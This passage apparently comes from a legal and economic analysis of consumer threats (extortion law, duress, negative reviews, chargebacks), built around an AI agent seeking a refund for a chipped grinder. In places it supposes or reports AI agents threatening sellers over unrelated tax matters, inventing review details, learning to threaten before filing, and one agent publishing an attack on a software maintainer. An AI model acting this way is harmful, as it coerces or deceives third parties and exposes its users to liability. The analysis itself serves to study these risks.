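Lord Burrows would also have treated a lawful threat as illegitimate if the threatener had both deliberately created or increased the target's vulnerability and made the demand in bad faith, without genuinely believing that it was owed the money or had a defense to the claim. The airline had increased Times Travel's vulnerability by cutting its supply of tickets. But the trial judge accepted that the airline genuinely believed it didn't owe the main disputed commission, so Times Travel lost on this test too.

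Lord Hodge thought a bad-faith demand, even combined with that kind of bargaining power, wasn't enough. English contract law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and no rule against unequal power. He also thought such a test would make commercial deals less certain, and that bad faith would be hard to prove because firms often make claims without a clear idea of their rights.

The difference could matter to a customer facing a powerful seller. Suppose an online marketplace threatens to close a small trader's account, which it is free to do, unless the trader drops a refund claim that the marketplace knows is valid. Lord Burrows might well find duress if the marketplace had first made the trader more dependent on it. The majority would require worse behavior than hard bargaining. Both opinions concern dealings between businesses, and a consumer may have other protection under statute.

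### The honest-claim defense

Someone who paid under duress can get the money back. Extortion, often called blackmail, is a crime. Each US state defines it separately, but many drew on the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template whose text dates from 1962 and that influenced the criminal codes of 34 states.

Section 223.4 of the Code treats extortion as theft by threat. The threats it covers include threats to accuse someone of an offense, to expose a damaging secret, and to cause an official to act. A final item covers threats of any other harm "which would not benefit the actor". The naming message seems to fall under this item, because publishing a packer's name would not benefit the buyer.

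The Code provides a defense for threats involving accusations, secrets or official action if the threatener honestly claimed the money as compensation for property or lawful services, or as restitution for harm done in the circumstances that the threatened action concerns. A restitution claim therefore requires a *nexus*, a connection between the threatened act and the underlying claim. The court message meets this requirement because the lawsuit would be about the chipped grinder, but the tax message doesn't because a report about sales tax has nothing to do with the chip.

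However, Section 223.1 of the Code separately gives anyone accused of theft a defense of honest claim of right, which the notes describe as applying to all forms of theft. Read literally, this defense could also excuse the tax message, because the buyer honestly thinks the shop owes $180. The narrower defense would then be largely redundant, so a buyer would be unwise to rely on the broader one.

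The New Jersey Courts tell juries in theft cases that a claim is honest if the defendant genuinely believed it, even if mistakenly. A buyer who really thinks a chip justifies a full refund can therefore be honest, even if a court would have awarded $36. The law leaves room for such people because, according to the commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS § 708-834*, it is hardly fair to punish someone for trying to recover their own goods, and the criminal law couldn't realistically stop them.

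States differ on how far the defense goes. The Pennsylvania General Assembly follows the Model Penal Code almost word for word. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 11. Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 847* has a stricter rule for threats of criminal charges. The defendant must have believed the charge was true, and their sole purpose must have been to get the victim to make good the wrong behind the charge. The Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS § 707-769* also requires a sole intention, but extends the defense to threats of official action that the defendant believed was justified.

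Under the Code, theft becomes a felony above $500, and a prosecutor may combine amounts from several victims if the thefts were part of one scheme. Attempts count toward the total. An agent could send three tax messages in a minute, and if each demanded $180, the total would be $540.

In England and Wales, section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an "unwarranted demand with menaces", made to gain something or to cause someone a loss. "Menaces" means threats, including threats of lawful acts. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that the threat is a proper way to reinforce it.

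The second belief serves much the same purpose as nexus in the Model Penal Code, but it depends on what the defendant actually believed. A buyer who sincerely thought that threatening a tax report was a proper way to get a refund might escape conviction in England for a message that has no defense under section 223.4, though a jury might not believe them. A buyer who thought "this is a bit low, but it will work" has no such defense, even if the shop owes the full amount.

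### When a demand letter becomes extortion

The leading American example of a demand letter going too far is the Supreme Court of California's *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006). In January 2003 the lawyer Dean Mauro wrote to the dancer Michael Flatley on behalf of a woman who accused him of rape. Flatley said the encounter was consensual, and the woman later dropped her lawsuit. In the letter, Mauro threatened to sue, which by itself would have been ordinary. He also threatened to send press releases to a long list of news outlets and to give the authorities any evidence of immigration, tax or Social Security violations. In phone calls over the next few days, he demanded a seven-figure payment and said the story would follow Flatley wherever he performed.

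Flatley sued Mauro for extortion. Mauro asked the court to strike the case under a state law that protects people from being sued over legitimate speech and petitioning. The Supreme Court of California refused, holding that the letter and calls were extortion as a matter of law, whether or not Flatley had committed the tax or immigration offenses. The threat to disclose crimes unrelated to the client's injury was itself evidence of extortion. Keeping the accusation vague was no defense, because a vague accusation can frighten its target more. Under California's statute, sending such a letter is punishable as though it had produced the money, so the sender of the tax message could be punished even if the owner ignored it.

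California has no honest-claim defense like the one in the Model Penal Code. Its courts have held since 1918 that nobody may threaten criminal accusations to collect a debt, even a real one. The opinion also describes a 1969 Vermont case that closely resembles the tax message. A divorce lawyer demanding a $175,000 settlement suggested that the client might report her husband to the tax authorities, and the court upheld the lawyer's extortion conviction.

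In a footnote, the judges limited the ruling to the "specific and extreme circumstances" of the case and added that rude or belligerent letters, including ones that threaten to sue or report a crime, are not necessarily extortion. Lower courts then disagreed about how much the footnote limited the ruling. According to Hinshaw's *Extortionate Demand Letter Not Protected by Anti-SLAPP Statute*, one appeals court held that any threat to report a crime is extortion when coupled with a demand for money.

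Putting the threat and the demand in separate messages doesn't excuse the threat. In *Stenehjem v. Sareen* (2014), a man threatened to report an alleged fraud on the government that had nothing to do with his own injury. His message named no sum, but the court read it alongside earlier messages that did demand money. In *Falcon Brands v. Mousavi & Lee*, the California Court of Appeal read a lawyer's escalating settlement emails in context and held that they weren't protected. Likewise, if an AI agent sends a polite request on Monday and mentions the other party's sales tax on Wednesday, the two messages together make one demand backed by a threat.

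In *Flickinger v. Finwall* (2022), the California Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. A homeowner demanded $125,000 from a contractor over an unfinished kitchen remodel. The contractor's lawyer replied that a lawsuit might lead Apple, the homeowner's employer, to investigate his dealings with its vendors. The contractor said the homeowner had paid for the work with illegal kickbacks and had told him not to get building permits because they would leave a public record of the spending. Since the missing permits were part of the dispute, the court found the kickbacks "reasonably connected" to it and held that the letter wasn't extortion as a matter of law.

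This nexus test is more generous than the Model Penal Code's, and judges can disagree about how to apply it. The same court criticized an earlier decision, *Malin v. Singer*, that had protected a threat to name a businessman's sexual partners in a complaint about misused company money. The court thought the names weren't even reasonably connected to the claim. The tax message would probably fail on either view. It might pass if the dispute were about tax, for example if the shop had charged the buyer sales tax and kept it.

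*Flickinger* is less helpful to consumers than it looks. The court asked whether the letter fell wholly outside the norms of the legal profession, and buyers and software have no comparable professional norms. In both *Flatley* and *Flickinger*, the courts were also applying a statute about protected speech to decide whether a civil suit could go ahead, and nobody was on trial for a crime.

### The factors that recur

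Good faith in the underlying claim matters under nearly all these tests, although in California it doesn't excuse a threat that the extortion statute covers. Truth protects the threatener less than most people would expect. A false accusation makes matters worse, but a threat can be wrong even when the accusation is true. The tax message, for example, has force because the grinder shop really does have a tax problem.

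Nexus is the most important difference between the court message and the tax message, and arithmetic shows why it should be. On the earlier figures, a full refund costs the shop $69 more than its own offer. Suppose a tax report would cost the owner $4,200. By the *p* × *h* > *c* rule, the owner should pay the full refund if there is even a 2% chance the buyer will report, however weak the claim about the chip.

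The strength of a threat to sue depends partly on the merits of the claim. Suppose the buyer will certainly sue, the loser pays a $30 filing fee, and a buyer who wins returns the grinder for a $180 refund. The owner then ends up with $45 after losing and $180 after winning, compared with $75 after settling. An owner who cares only about money should settle if the buyer's chance of winning is above 78%. The time spent in court also matters. If the owner would lose a morning's work worth $60 as well, that threshold falls to 33%, though a weak claim still makes a weaker threat than a strong one.

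Proportion has less support in the law. Lord Hodge noted that English courts haven't adopted an Australian textbook's suggestion that a disproportionate lawful threat is illegitimate. The fairness of the bargain plays a similar role in the Restatement. A nexus requirement often keeps threats in proportion anyway. In a small-claims case over a $180 grinder, for example, the shop can't lose much more than the price of the grinder and a morning's work.

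The last factor is whether the threatener gains anything from the act apart from its use as pressure. A lawsuit offers such a gain, but reporting someone to the tax authority doesn't, for the reason given under warnings, unless the state pays informants. The Restatement and the Model Penal Code refer to this factor directly, and Elhauge's question about contrived threats is similar.

| Test | Court message | Tax message |
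|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 176 | Proper if made in good faith | Improper if it threatens prosecution; otherwise depends on the fairness of the bargain |
| Model Penal Code, section 223.4 | Defense available, because the lawsuit concerns the chip | No defense under this section |
| Theft Act 1968, section 21 | Lawful if the buyer believes in the claim and thinks suing is a proper threat | Blackmail unless the buyer believes that a tax report is a proper threat |
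| *Times Travel*, majority | Not duress | Possibly duress if the owner's conduct is criminal |
| California extortion law | Ordinary settlement demand | Probably extortion if it suggests a crime |

The word "criminal" matters in several of these cells. Failing to collect sales tax may be an honest mistake that leads only to a bill, and in California threatening to report a civil matter is legally safer than threatening to report a crime. If an agent writes "we will report it" without knowing whether the matter is civil or criminal, the owner may assume it is criminal.

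### When software wrote the letter

A court can judge nexus and proportion mostly by comparing the letter with the dispute. Other tests depend on the state of mind of whoever makes the threat, including whether they act in good faith, believe the accusation is true, believe the threat is proper, and seek only what is owed. When a program makes the threat, a court would probably look at the user's state of mind rather than look for one in the program.

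If the user told the agent to bring up the shop's taxes, or read and approved the draft, sending the threat through software is unlikely to make it legal. The Supreme Court of California said that a threat doesn't become legal when "laundered by transmission through the offices of an attorney". But unlike Mauro, whom Flatley could sue, an agent can't be a defendant, which leaves only the user and perhaps the company that runs the agent.

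The case is harder when the user said only "get the whole $180 back" and went to work. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that this user purposely threatened anyone, but the user also can't easily use the defenses, because they depend on what the accused believed. In Delaware and Hawaii, the accused must have believed that the accusation was true or that the official action was justified, and a user who has never heard of the shop's tax problem believes neither. Under section 21, likewise, a threat is warranted only if the person making the demand believes that the threat is proper.

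The owner may be able to recover the money even if the user committed no crime. According to Mondaq's *Lawful Act Economic Duress*, the majority view in *Times Travel* was that behavior matters, not belief in the legitimacy of the demand. On that approach, an innocent user could still have to return a refund that the agent got by illegitimate pressure, if agency law treats the agent's message as the user's own. A user who learns what the agent wrote and keeps the money would find it harder to claim innocence.

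Even the court message's legal protection depends on the buyer's intentions. The privilege that protected the lawyer's letter in *Flickinger* covers a letter sent before a lawsuit only if the lawsuit is "contemplated in good faith and under serious consideration". An agent's threat may not meet that condition if the buyer had never thought about suing.

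## Threats of negative reviews

A threat to post a bad review is easy to believe because a review, unlike a lawsuit, is free and takes only a minute. The review can stay beside a business's name for years, and the owner can reply to an honest one but usually can't get it taken down.

A negative review hurts a shop by putting off potential customers. They can't inspect the stock of the shops they are choosing between, so they look at average ratings. If a shop has *n* ratings with an average of *A* stars, a new one-star rating lowers the average by (*A* − 1)/(*n* + 1). A shop with 20 ratings averaging 4.8 falls to 4.62. A shop with 1,000 ratings and the same average loses less than a hundredth of a star, so a large retailer can ignore a threat that would worry the owner of a small shop.

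### What a rating is worth

The best-known measurement of how ratings affect revenue comes from Michael Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), a study of restaurants on the review site Yelp. Luca used the fact that Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.24 shows three stars and one averaging 3.26 shows three and a half, though the food is presumably about equally good. If revenue jumps at these thresholds, the displayed stars are probably the cause. Simply comparing highly rated restaurants with poorly rated ones wouldn't isolate the effect of the stars, because good food brings in both stars and customers.

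Luca matched Yelp ratings with revenue records from Washington State. The data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). An extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%, but only at independent restaurants, perhaps because diners already know what a chain serves.

If the grinder shop sells $25,000 of goods a year and its sales respond to ratings as those restaurants' did, losing 0.18 stars would cost it between $226 and $407 a year, so the owner's guess of $300 is reasonable. On a site that rounds ratings as Yelp did, the actual loss would depend on the shop's starting rating. A fall from 4.8 to 4.62 would lower the displayed rating from five stars to four and a half and cost the shop $625 to $1,125 a year, while a fall from 4.7 to 4.52 wouldn't change the displayed rating. An agent could easily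 work out which shops have ratings just above a rounding threshold.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the histories of eBay sellers. Before the first negative feedback, a seller's sales grew by 5% a week, and afterward they shrank by 8% a week. At those rates, a seller with $1,000 of weekly sales would have $1,216 after four weeks of growth, or $716 after four weeks of decline. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but did much less damage, so the threat of a negative review is strongest against a seller with a clean record. Some of the decline may have had other causes, since a seller whose service is getting worse will both lose customers and collect bad feedback.

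Both studies are old, and neither measures how much a star is worth in 2026. More recent evidence mostly shows that people still use reviews and still threaten sellers with them. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on reviews and social media endorsements* cites research by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in which more than half of UK adults relied on online reviews. PPC Land's *Amazon's anti-manipulation rules tested as buyer feedback threats spread* (2026) describes customers who threaten Amazon sellers with one-star feedback to get refunds. That report is based on forum and LinkedIn posts, so it doesn't show how common the threats are.

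### What happens when a shop buys off a review

Suppose the buyer has already posted a one-star review over the chipped grinder. The buyer demands the full $180 in return for deleting it, and the owner agrees. The buyer ends up $34 better off than under the owner's first offer, and the owner gives up $69 to avoid losing $300. Later customers, who had no say in the deal, lose the information in the review.

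Deleting one negative review does little harm, but many deletions can distort a shop's rating. Suppose 100 customers review a shop, of whom 80 give five stars and 20 give one. The average is 4.20. If the shop pays 15 of the 20 unhappy customers to delete their reviews, 85 reviews remain and the average rises to 4.76. One customer in five had a bad experience, but only one in 17 of the remaining reviews is negative.

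Suppose an intact grinder is worth $20 more to a typical buyer than it costs, and a chipped one $70 less. If one grinder in five is chipped, customers of this shop come out $2 ahead on average, before any refunds. The remaining reviews would lead them to expect almost $15. If a rival's grinder would have left them $10 ahead, each customer who trusts the rating loses $8 by choosing the wrong shop. Over 500 sales, customers lose $4,000, while the shop spent only $1,035 on the 15 deletions. The rival loses those 500 sales, though the only difference between the shops may be that it packs its grinders properly.

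The buyer could instead edit the review to read "arrived chipped, full refund in two days". Later customers would learn about both the packing and the owner's response.

### Whom the rules bind

The main US regulation is the Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced since October 2024. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a form letter to suspected violators, puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. Most of the rule applies only to businesses, which may not create reviews that misrepresent a customer's experience or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. If the grinder shop paid a buyer for a promised five-star review, only the owner would be breaking the rule.

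One part of the rule protects reviewers. It forbids "anyone" from using groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations to prevent or remove a review. A buyer who threatens to post a review isn't trying to prevent or remove one, so the rule doesn't cover that threat.

The rule also does not forbid a shop from paying for a review to be deleted. FTC staff confirm this in published answers to businesses' questions, but they warn that paying customers to remove truthful negative reviews may still be unfair or deceptive under the broader FTC Act. A shop may contact unhappy customers to fix the problem, and may ask satisfied ones to update their reviews.

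The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 also restrains sellers by voiding terms in standard-form contracts that ban honest reviews or penalize customers for writing them. The act probably doesn't cover a silence clause that a buyer and an owner negotiated over one grinder. The same clause would be harder to defend if a firm's agent attached it to every refund on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

UK law is stricter about deals in which a customer agrees not to leave a negative review. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and paid reviews that don't disclose the payment. Guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes the ban as covering traders who submit, commission or publish such reviews, which leaves out ordinary customers. According to SCL, the CMA also tells firms not to offer to resolve a dispute on the condition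 that the customer doesn't leave a negative review. The CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the act in March 2026. It can fine a firm up to 10% of its global turnover, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*.

A customer's own threat is mainly a matter for the platforms, and their policies differ:

- Airbnb forbids guests to threaten a negative review to get "unwarranted" compensation. It separately forbids anyone to withhold a review in exchange for a refund, so even a guest who is owed the money may not trade silence for it.
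- eBay's *Feedback policy* gives the example of a buyer who demands a free memory card and case with a camera or else will leave negative feedback. eBay removes such feedback. eBay's *Abusive buyer policy* for Canada forbids buyers even to request a partial refund without returning the item, which would rule out asking for the $70 settlement that suited both sides in the grinder dispute.
- Google's *Prohibited & restricted content* bars businesses from offering anything for the removal of a negative review. Google's *Report negative review extortion scams on your Business Profile* lets them report people who demand money for removing reviews, but mostly has in mind gangs that post a burst of one- and two-star ratings. It is less clear what Google would do about one real customer who asks for a refund before posting.

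| Rule | What sellers may not do | Does it cover a customer's threat to post? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC review rule | Create fake reviews, or pay for reviews of a set sentiment | No |
| Consumer Review Fairness Act | Use standard terms that ban honest reviews | No |
| UK ban on fake reviews | Submit, commission or publish fake reviews | No |
| Airbnb policy | Trade anything of value for a review or for silence | Yes |
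| eBay policy | Manipulate feedback | Yes, at least when the buyer demands extras |
| Google policy | Offer incentives for removal | Clearly only for demands to be paid for removal |

Platforms enforce these policies by deleting reviews and restricting accounts, so a buyer who threatens a seller may lose the right to post the review. The policies can also hurt honest customers. In a case that eGlobal Travel Media describes, an Airbnb host allegedly doctored text messages to get a guest's negative review removed, apparently by making it look as if the guest had offered to withhold it. An agent that actually sends such a message gives the seller real evidence for getting the review removed.

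eBay has moved the other way on one point. It used to remove negative feedback in some cases where the seller had accepted a free return and given a refund. It stopped on May 1, 2026, citing new regulations on practices that could appear to suppress negative feedback. A refund on eBay therefore no longer wipes out the complaint that led to it.

### Levitt v. Yelp

The general law of extortion applies to customers. In the leading American decision about reviews and economic threats, *Boris Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (Berzon, 2014), four small businesses accused Yelp of using their ratings to make them buy advertising at $300 to $1,200 a month.

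Boris Levitt, who restored furniture, said several five-star reviews vanished two days after he turned down a sales call from Yelp, and his rating fell from four and a half stars to three and a half. Tracy Chan, a dentist, said Yelp removed nine five-star reviews after she also turned down a sales call, which cut her rating from five stars to three. She signed a contract out of fear, and within days she had four stars. An animal hospital and a car body shop made similar claims and also accused Yelp of writing bad reviews itself.

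The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case. It found too few facts to suggest that Yelp had written any of the reviews. Even assuming that Yelp had manipulated the ratings as the owners described, the court found no extortion.

The court reasoned that much lawful business involves fear of losing money, so extortion requires a *wrongful* use of that fear. The owners had to show either that they had a pre-existing right to be free from the threatened harm or that Yelp had no right to seek payment for what it was selling. Chan had no right to have good reviews appear on Yelp's site, because no contract or law required Yelp to publish them, and she did not allege that the advertising was worthless. Yelp's pressure was therefore "at most, hard bargaining". Judge Berzon relied on an older rule that people may generally threaten to do what they are entitled to do.

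The court's decision concerns only economic harm. A footnote distinguishes this from threats to accuse someone of a crime, so the decision is compatible with *Flatley*. If the rule were taken literally and applied beyond economic harm, most blackmail would be legal and the paradox of blackmail would disappear.

The review message is as acceptable under this test as under a rights baseline, provided the review is honest and the buyer is owed a refund. A buyer who dropped the grinder and blamed the shop has no lawful claim to the money, so the same message could be extortion. A false review would raise a further problem because sellers have some legal protection against damaging falsehoods. The court left open whether threatening to post a false review could count as wrongful.

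The Yelp case is only a limited guide. The judges stressed that some other legal claim might cover what Yelp allegedly did, and a federal court's reading of California's extortion statute doesn't bind that state's own courts. Yelp was also selling advertising, which had some value apart from the threat, while a buyer with a weak refund claim has little to offer except not posting a bad review.

### Speech, notice and silence

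The first argument for allowing the review message is free speech. If customers may publish an honest account of a purchase, it is odd to forbid them from telling the seller first that they plan to. The warning also helps the seller, who may not know that the grinders are arriving chipped, by giving them time to refund the buyer and pack the next box better. For a claim worth $144, a review may also be the only pressure a customer can afford to apply.

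This is a convincing defense of posting the review and telling the seller about it, but a poor defense of the buyer taking money to withhold it, because a plain warning that an honest review is coming gives the seller just as much notice.

A defender of the deal could reply that most of these reviews would never have been written. If only 5% of unhappy buyers post without prompting, 20 unhappy buyers would produce one review, so paying all 20 for their silence deprives the public of only that one. This is a good argument where nobody has posted yet, but it doesn't justify paying buyers to delete existing reviews, and it will weaken if agents make reviewing so easy that many more unhappy buyers do it.

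The buyer can also give up the deal and still get the refund. Suppose a review that mentions both the chip and a prompt refund would cost the shop $120, while one that describes a refusal would cost it $300. By paying, the owner still avoids $180 of harm at a cost of $69. The buyer can get the full $180 refund, and later customers can still read about the chip.

### When an agent writes the review

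The agent can tell from the photograph and the emails that the coffee grinder's housing was chipped, when the parcel came and what the owner offered. It hasn't used the grinder, so it doesn't know whether the motor is loud or the grounds are uneven. A language model asked for a persuasive one-star review may well add such details, because grinder reviews often contain them.

UK law, as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, defines fake reviews as ones that "purport to be, but are not, based on a person's genuine experience". Under that definition, a review that an agent drafts from the buyer's own account should not count as fake, but the invented complaint about the grounds should. Airbnb expressly accepts reviews submitted on behalf of someone who took part in the booking. But Google treats product reviews "primarily generated" by AI as spam, even if they are accurate, according to Search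 Engine Land's *New Google Merchant Center policy*.

If an AI agent invents a detail in a review, its maker may face more legal risk than its user. The FTC's rule on false reviews exempts ordinary consumers but applies to any business that writes or creates a false review. It is unsettled whether a company "writes" a review that its agent posts for a user. Another worry is that agents will publish attacks on people, as one already did to a maintainer of the matplotlib software library who turned down its code.

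The number of bad reviews matters more to the threat than who writes them. One would take the grinder shop from 4.8 stars to 4.62, but ten would take it to 3.53. Ten unhappy customers on their own might post only one or two reviews, but if they all used an agent that always carries out its threats, they would post ten. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers could also learn which shops pay and press them harder.

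The effect on public reviews depends largely on how the company sets up its agents. If the agents help every willing customer post an honest review, whether or not the shop pays, later buyers learn more than they do now. If the agents offer to withhold reviews in exchange for refunds, the reviews most likely to disappear are the ones that would warn buyers about the worst shops, because those shops have the most unhappy customers to pay.

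Google may remove even accurate reviews if they are posted in bulk. It forbids posting the same content from several accounts, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updated The Business Profile Review Policies* (2026) quotes newer wording against "unusual volumes or patterns" that suggest manipulation. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews in 2025 for breaking its policies, and that it now pauses new reviews on a profile after a sudden spike in spam. Forty truthful complaints written in one agent's style and posted in the week after a bad batch of grinders could look much like an attack.

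An agent company might also be tempted to charge shops for protection from its own users' bad reviews. That would probably be illegal in the UK, because the ban also covers offering traders services that help suppress adverse reviews, according to Business Companion, a guide to trading law. In the United States, the company might cite *Levitt* and call the charge hard bargaining, but unlike Yelp, it would have no advertising to offer shops in return.

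## Threats of chargebacks and card disputes

A card dispute takes back money a shop has already received, whereas a bad review drives away future customers. The shop usually also pays a fee, whether or not the customer was right. Customers can often start a dispute in a banking app without speaking to the seller.

### From the claim to the ruling

A disputed card payment involves two financial firms. The *issuer* is the bank that gave the buyer the card. The *acquirer* is the bank or payment processor that collects card payments for the seller. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard sets the rules that both firms follow.

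The buyer tells the issuer what went wrong, and the issuer files the claim under one of the network's reason codes. In Visa's 2024 guidelines for merchants, code 13.3 covers goods that are defective or not as described, such as the chipped grinder, 13.1 covers goods that never arrived, and 10.4 covers online payments that the cardholder denies authorizing. Buyers usually have 120 days to open a Visa dispute, though according to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, the start date depends on the type of claim.

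The acquirer then takes the disputed amount out of the seller's account and tells the seller, who can accept the loss or reply with evidence. If the account is empty, the acquirer has to cover the loss, so it has its own reason to avoid sellers who attract disputes.

Meanwhile, the issuer may put the money back in the buyer's account as a *provisional credit*. This matters most for debit cards, because the money has already left the account, whereas a credit card holder can leave the disputed amount unpaid. The issuer can take the credit back if it finds no error (Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*).

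If neither side gives up, a dispute over faulty goods goes through four more steps. The Visa limits below come from a process summary by Visa (2016), and the Mastercard limits from Elavon's *MasterCard Reason Codes*, an acquirer's guide.

| Step | Who acts | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with evidence | Acquirer | 30 days | 45 days |
| Reject the reply ("pre-arbitration") | Issuer | 30 days | 45 days |
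| Answer the rejection | Acquirer | 30 days | 30 days |
| Ask the network to rule ("arbitration") | Issuer | 10 days | 10 days |
| Longest total | | 100 days | 130 days |

Merchants get less time than their acquirers to respond to a chargeback. The processor Adyen gives merchants 9 or 18 days to send their documents and does not let them add anything later, according to its *Visa chargebacks*.

At arbitration, the card network decides from the documents. Adyen warns that losing a Mastercard case can cost the merchant up to $600, and Chargeflow gives the same figure for Visa's ruling fee. If the loser pays $600, asking for a ruling on a $180 grinder is worthwhile only when *q* × 180 is greater than (1 − *q*) × 600, where *q* is the chance of winning. This requires *q* to be above 77%. Most disputes of this size probably end earlier because the side that would have to ask for a ruling gives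 up.

The issuer makes the first decision, and it has an interest in siding with its customer. Doing so keeps the customer, and the issuer can often pass the cost to the seller. Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a report by the research firm Javelin that Mastercard sponsored, found that almost 90% of disputes end in the consumer's favor. Of the issuers surveyed, 76% saw customers use a card more after winning a dispute that didn't involve fraud. Visa weakens this incentive slightly by charging US issuers $5 for each dispute above certain limits, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*.

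### The cardholder's legal rights

Card network rules are private rules for banks, processors and merchants. Cardholders also have legal rights against their own bank. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act and its implementing regulation give credit card holders two ways to dispute a charge.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* sets out the procedure for disputing billing errors, which include unauthorized charges and goods that never arrived or weren't delivered as agreed. The buyer must write to the bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, but doesn't have to contact the seller first. The bank has 30 days to acknowledge the claim and two billing cycles, or at most 90 days, to resolve it. Until then, it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report it as delinquent.

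After that period, the bank can't reverse a credit it gave for the error, even if new evidence shows that the buyer was wrong. Since a Visa dispute can last 100 days, the bank may have to make its final decision on the buyer's claim before it knows whether it can recover the money from the seller.

The chipped grinder may not count as a billing error, because the rule excludes disputes about the quality of goods the buyer has accepted. State law determines whether someone who unpacked and used a grinder has accepted it. A buyer who has accepted it can still use the other route and raise most claims against the seller with the card issuer. Under the CFPB regulation, the buyer must first try in good faith to settle with the seller. The purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of home, and state law determines where an online purchase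 took place. The claim can't exceed what the buyer still owes on the purchase, so a buyer who has paid off the card can't withhold anything.

British credit card holders have a stronger right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the card company jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract. Section 75 applies to items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, even if the buyer paid only a deposit by card. It has no distance limit, and the claim can exceed the unpaid balance. It doesn't cover ordinary debit card payments, so those buyers rely on the network's chargeback rules.

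These laws determine what the bank owes the buyer, while network rules determine whether the bank can recover the money from the seller. A buyer who lives 2,000 miles from the grinder shop might have no claim under the American 100-mile rule but still win a chargeback under code 13.3. In the UK, a bank might owe its customer money under section 75 after the chargeback deadline has passed. A chargeback doesn't settle the contract between the buyer and the seller, so either could still sue, although few shops would do so over $180.

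### When a refund is cheaper than being right

Suppose a seller pays a $20 fee for every dispute, win or lose, spends $15 of staff time on each reply, and loses 60% of the disputes it contests. If the customer keeps the goods either way, a refund on a sale of price *P* costs the seller *P*. Refusing and then contesting the dispute costs $35 + 0.6*P* on average. The refund is cheaper whenever:

35 + 0.6*P* > *P*, which means *P* < $87.50.

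Refusing a refund on a $40 sale costs the seller $59, so the seller saves $19 by granting it, even if the customer is wrong. If contesting a dispute costs *F* and the seller's chance of losing is *L*, refunding costs less than contesting when the price is below *F*/(1 − *L*).

| Seller's chance of losing | Break-even price if a dispute costs $35 | Break-even price if a dispute costs $128 |
|---|---|---|
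| 0% | $35 | $128 |
| 30% | $50 | $183 |
| 60% | $87.50 | $320 |
| 90% | $350 | $1,280 |

Even a seller who is certain to win loses money by refusing a refund on any sale below the cost of the dispute.

The $128 figure is the average that merchants reported to Escalent, made up of $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal costs. The survey covered online and subscription merchants with at least $100 million in annual revenue, so it is weak evidence of what a dispute costs a small shop owner who handles it personally. A 90% chance of losing is probably too high for most sellers who contest a claim, because Escalent's similar figure covers all disputes, including those in which the customer was right.

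This assumes the customer will certainly file. If the chance of filing is *p* and the sale price is *P* dollars, the seller should refund only when *p* is greater than *P*/(35 + 0.6*P*), which is 68% for a $40 sale. An agent that always files would exceed that threshold.

Once the customer files a dispute, the seller has to pay the $20 fee whether or not it contests. Contesting then costs $15 + 0.6*P*, which is less than conceding for any sale above $37.50. A seller facing a claim between $37.50 and $87.50 would therefore refund the customer to prevent a dispute, but contest one that the customer had already filed. Against such a seller, a credible threat gets the customer the full price, while filing gets 60% of it on average, so an agent that learns from results would learn to threaten before filing.

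At $180, the merits of the dispute matter more. The owner has apologized for the chip in writing, so suppose the shop would lose 90% of the time. Visa warns merchants that a buyer who wins a dispute may also keep the goods. If the buyer would keep the grinder after winning, contesting the dispute leaves the shop with $180 − $35 − $162, or −$17 on average. A full refund and a returned grinder would leave it with $75. Now suppose the buyer had dropped the grinder and the owner could show it arrived intact, so the shop had only a 20% chance of losing. Contesting would leave the shop with $180 − $35 − $36, or $109 on average, and the owner should refuse.

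### Monitoring programs

Card networks also penalize sellers for too many disputes. In June 2025, Visa combined its earlier programs into a new version of the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). Each month, Visa adds the fraud reports and disputes on a seller's online and other remote payments, then divides the total by the number of such payments settled. Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026) warns that winning a dispute doesn't remove it from the ratio.

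Visa (2025) set the "excessive" level for most merchants at 2.2%, then lowered it to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the EU and Asia Pacific on April 1, 2026. In those regions, the limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. According to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP*, a notice from the processor Checkout.com, Visa charges $8 per fraud report or dispute once a merchant has exceeded the limit more than once in 12 months. One more dispute might therefore bring a large seller just below both limits about $12,000 in fees for that month. Such a seller would do better to refund a customer $40 than to risk the dispute, although neither the customer nor an agent would normally know how close the seller was to the limits.

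The smallest sellers can't reach Visa's merchant limit. At $25,000 a year, the grinder shop sells about 12 grinders a month, so it would stay below the minimum count even if buyers disputed every purchase. It would also stay far below the threshold for Mastercard's program, which starts at 100 chargebacks a month, according to Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

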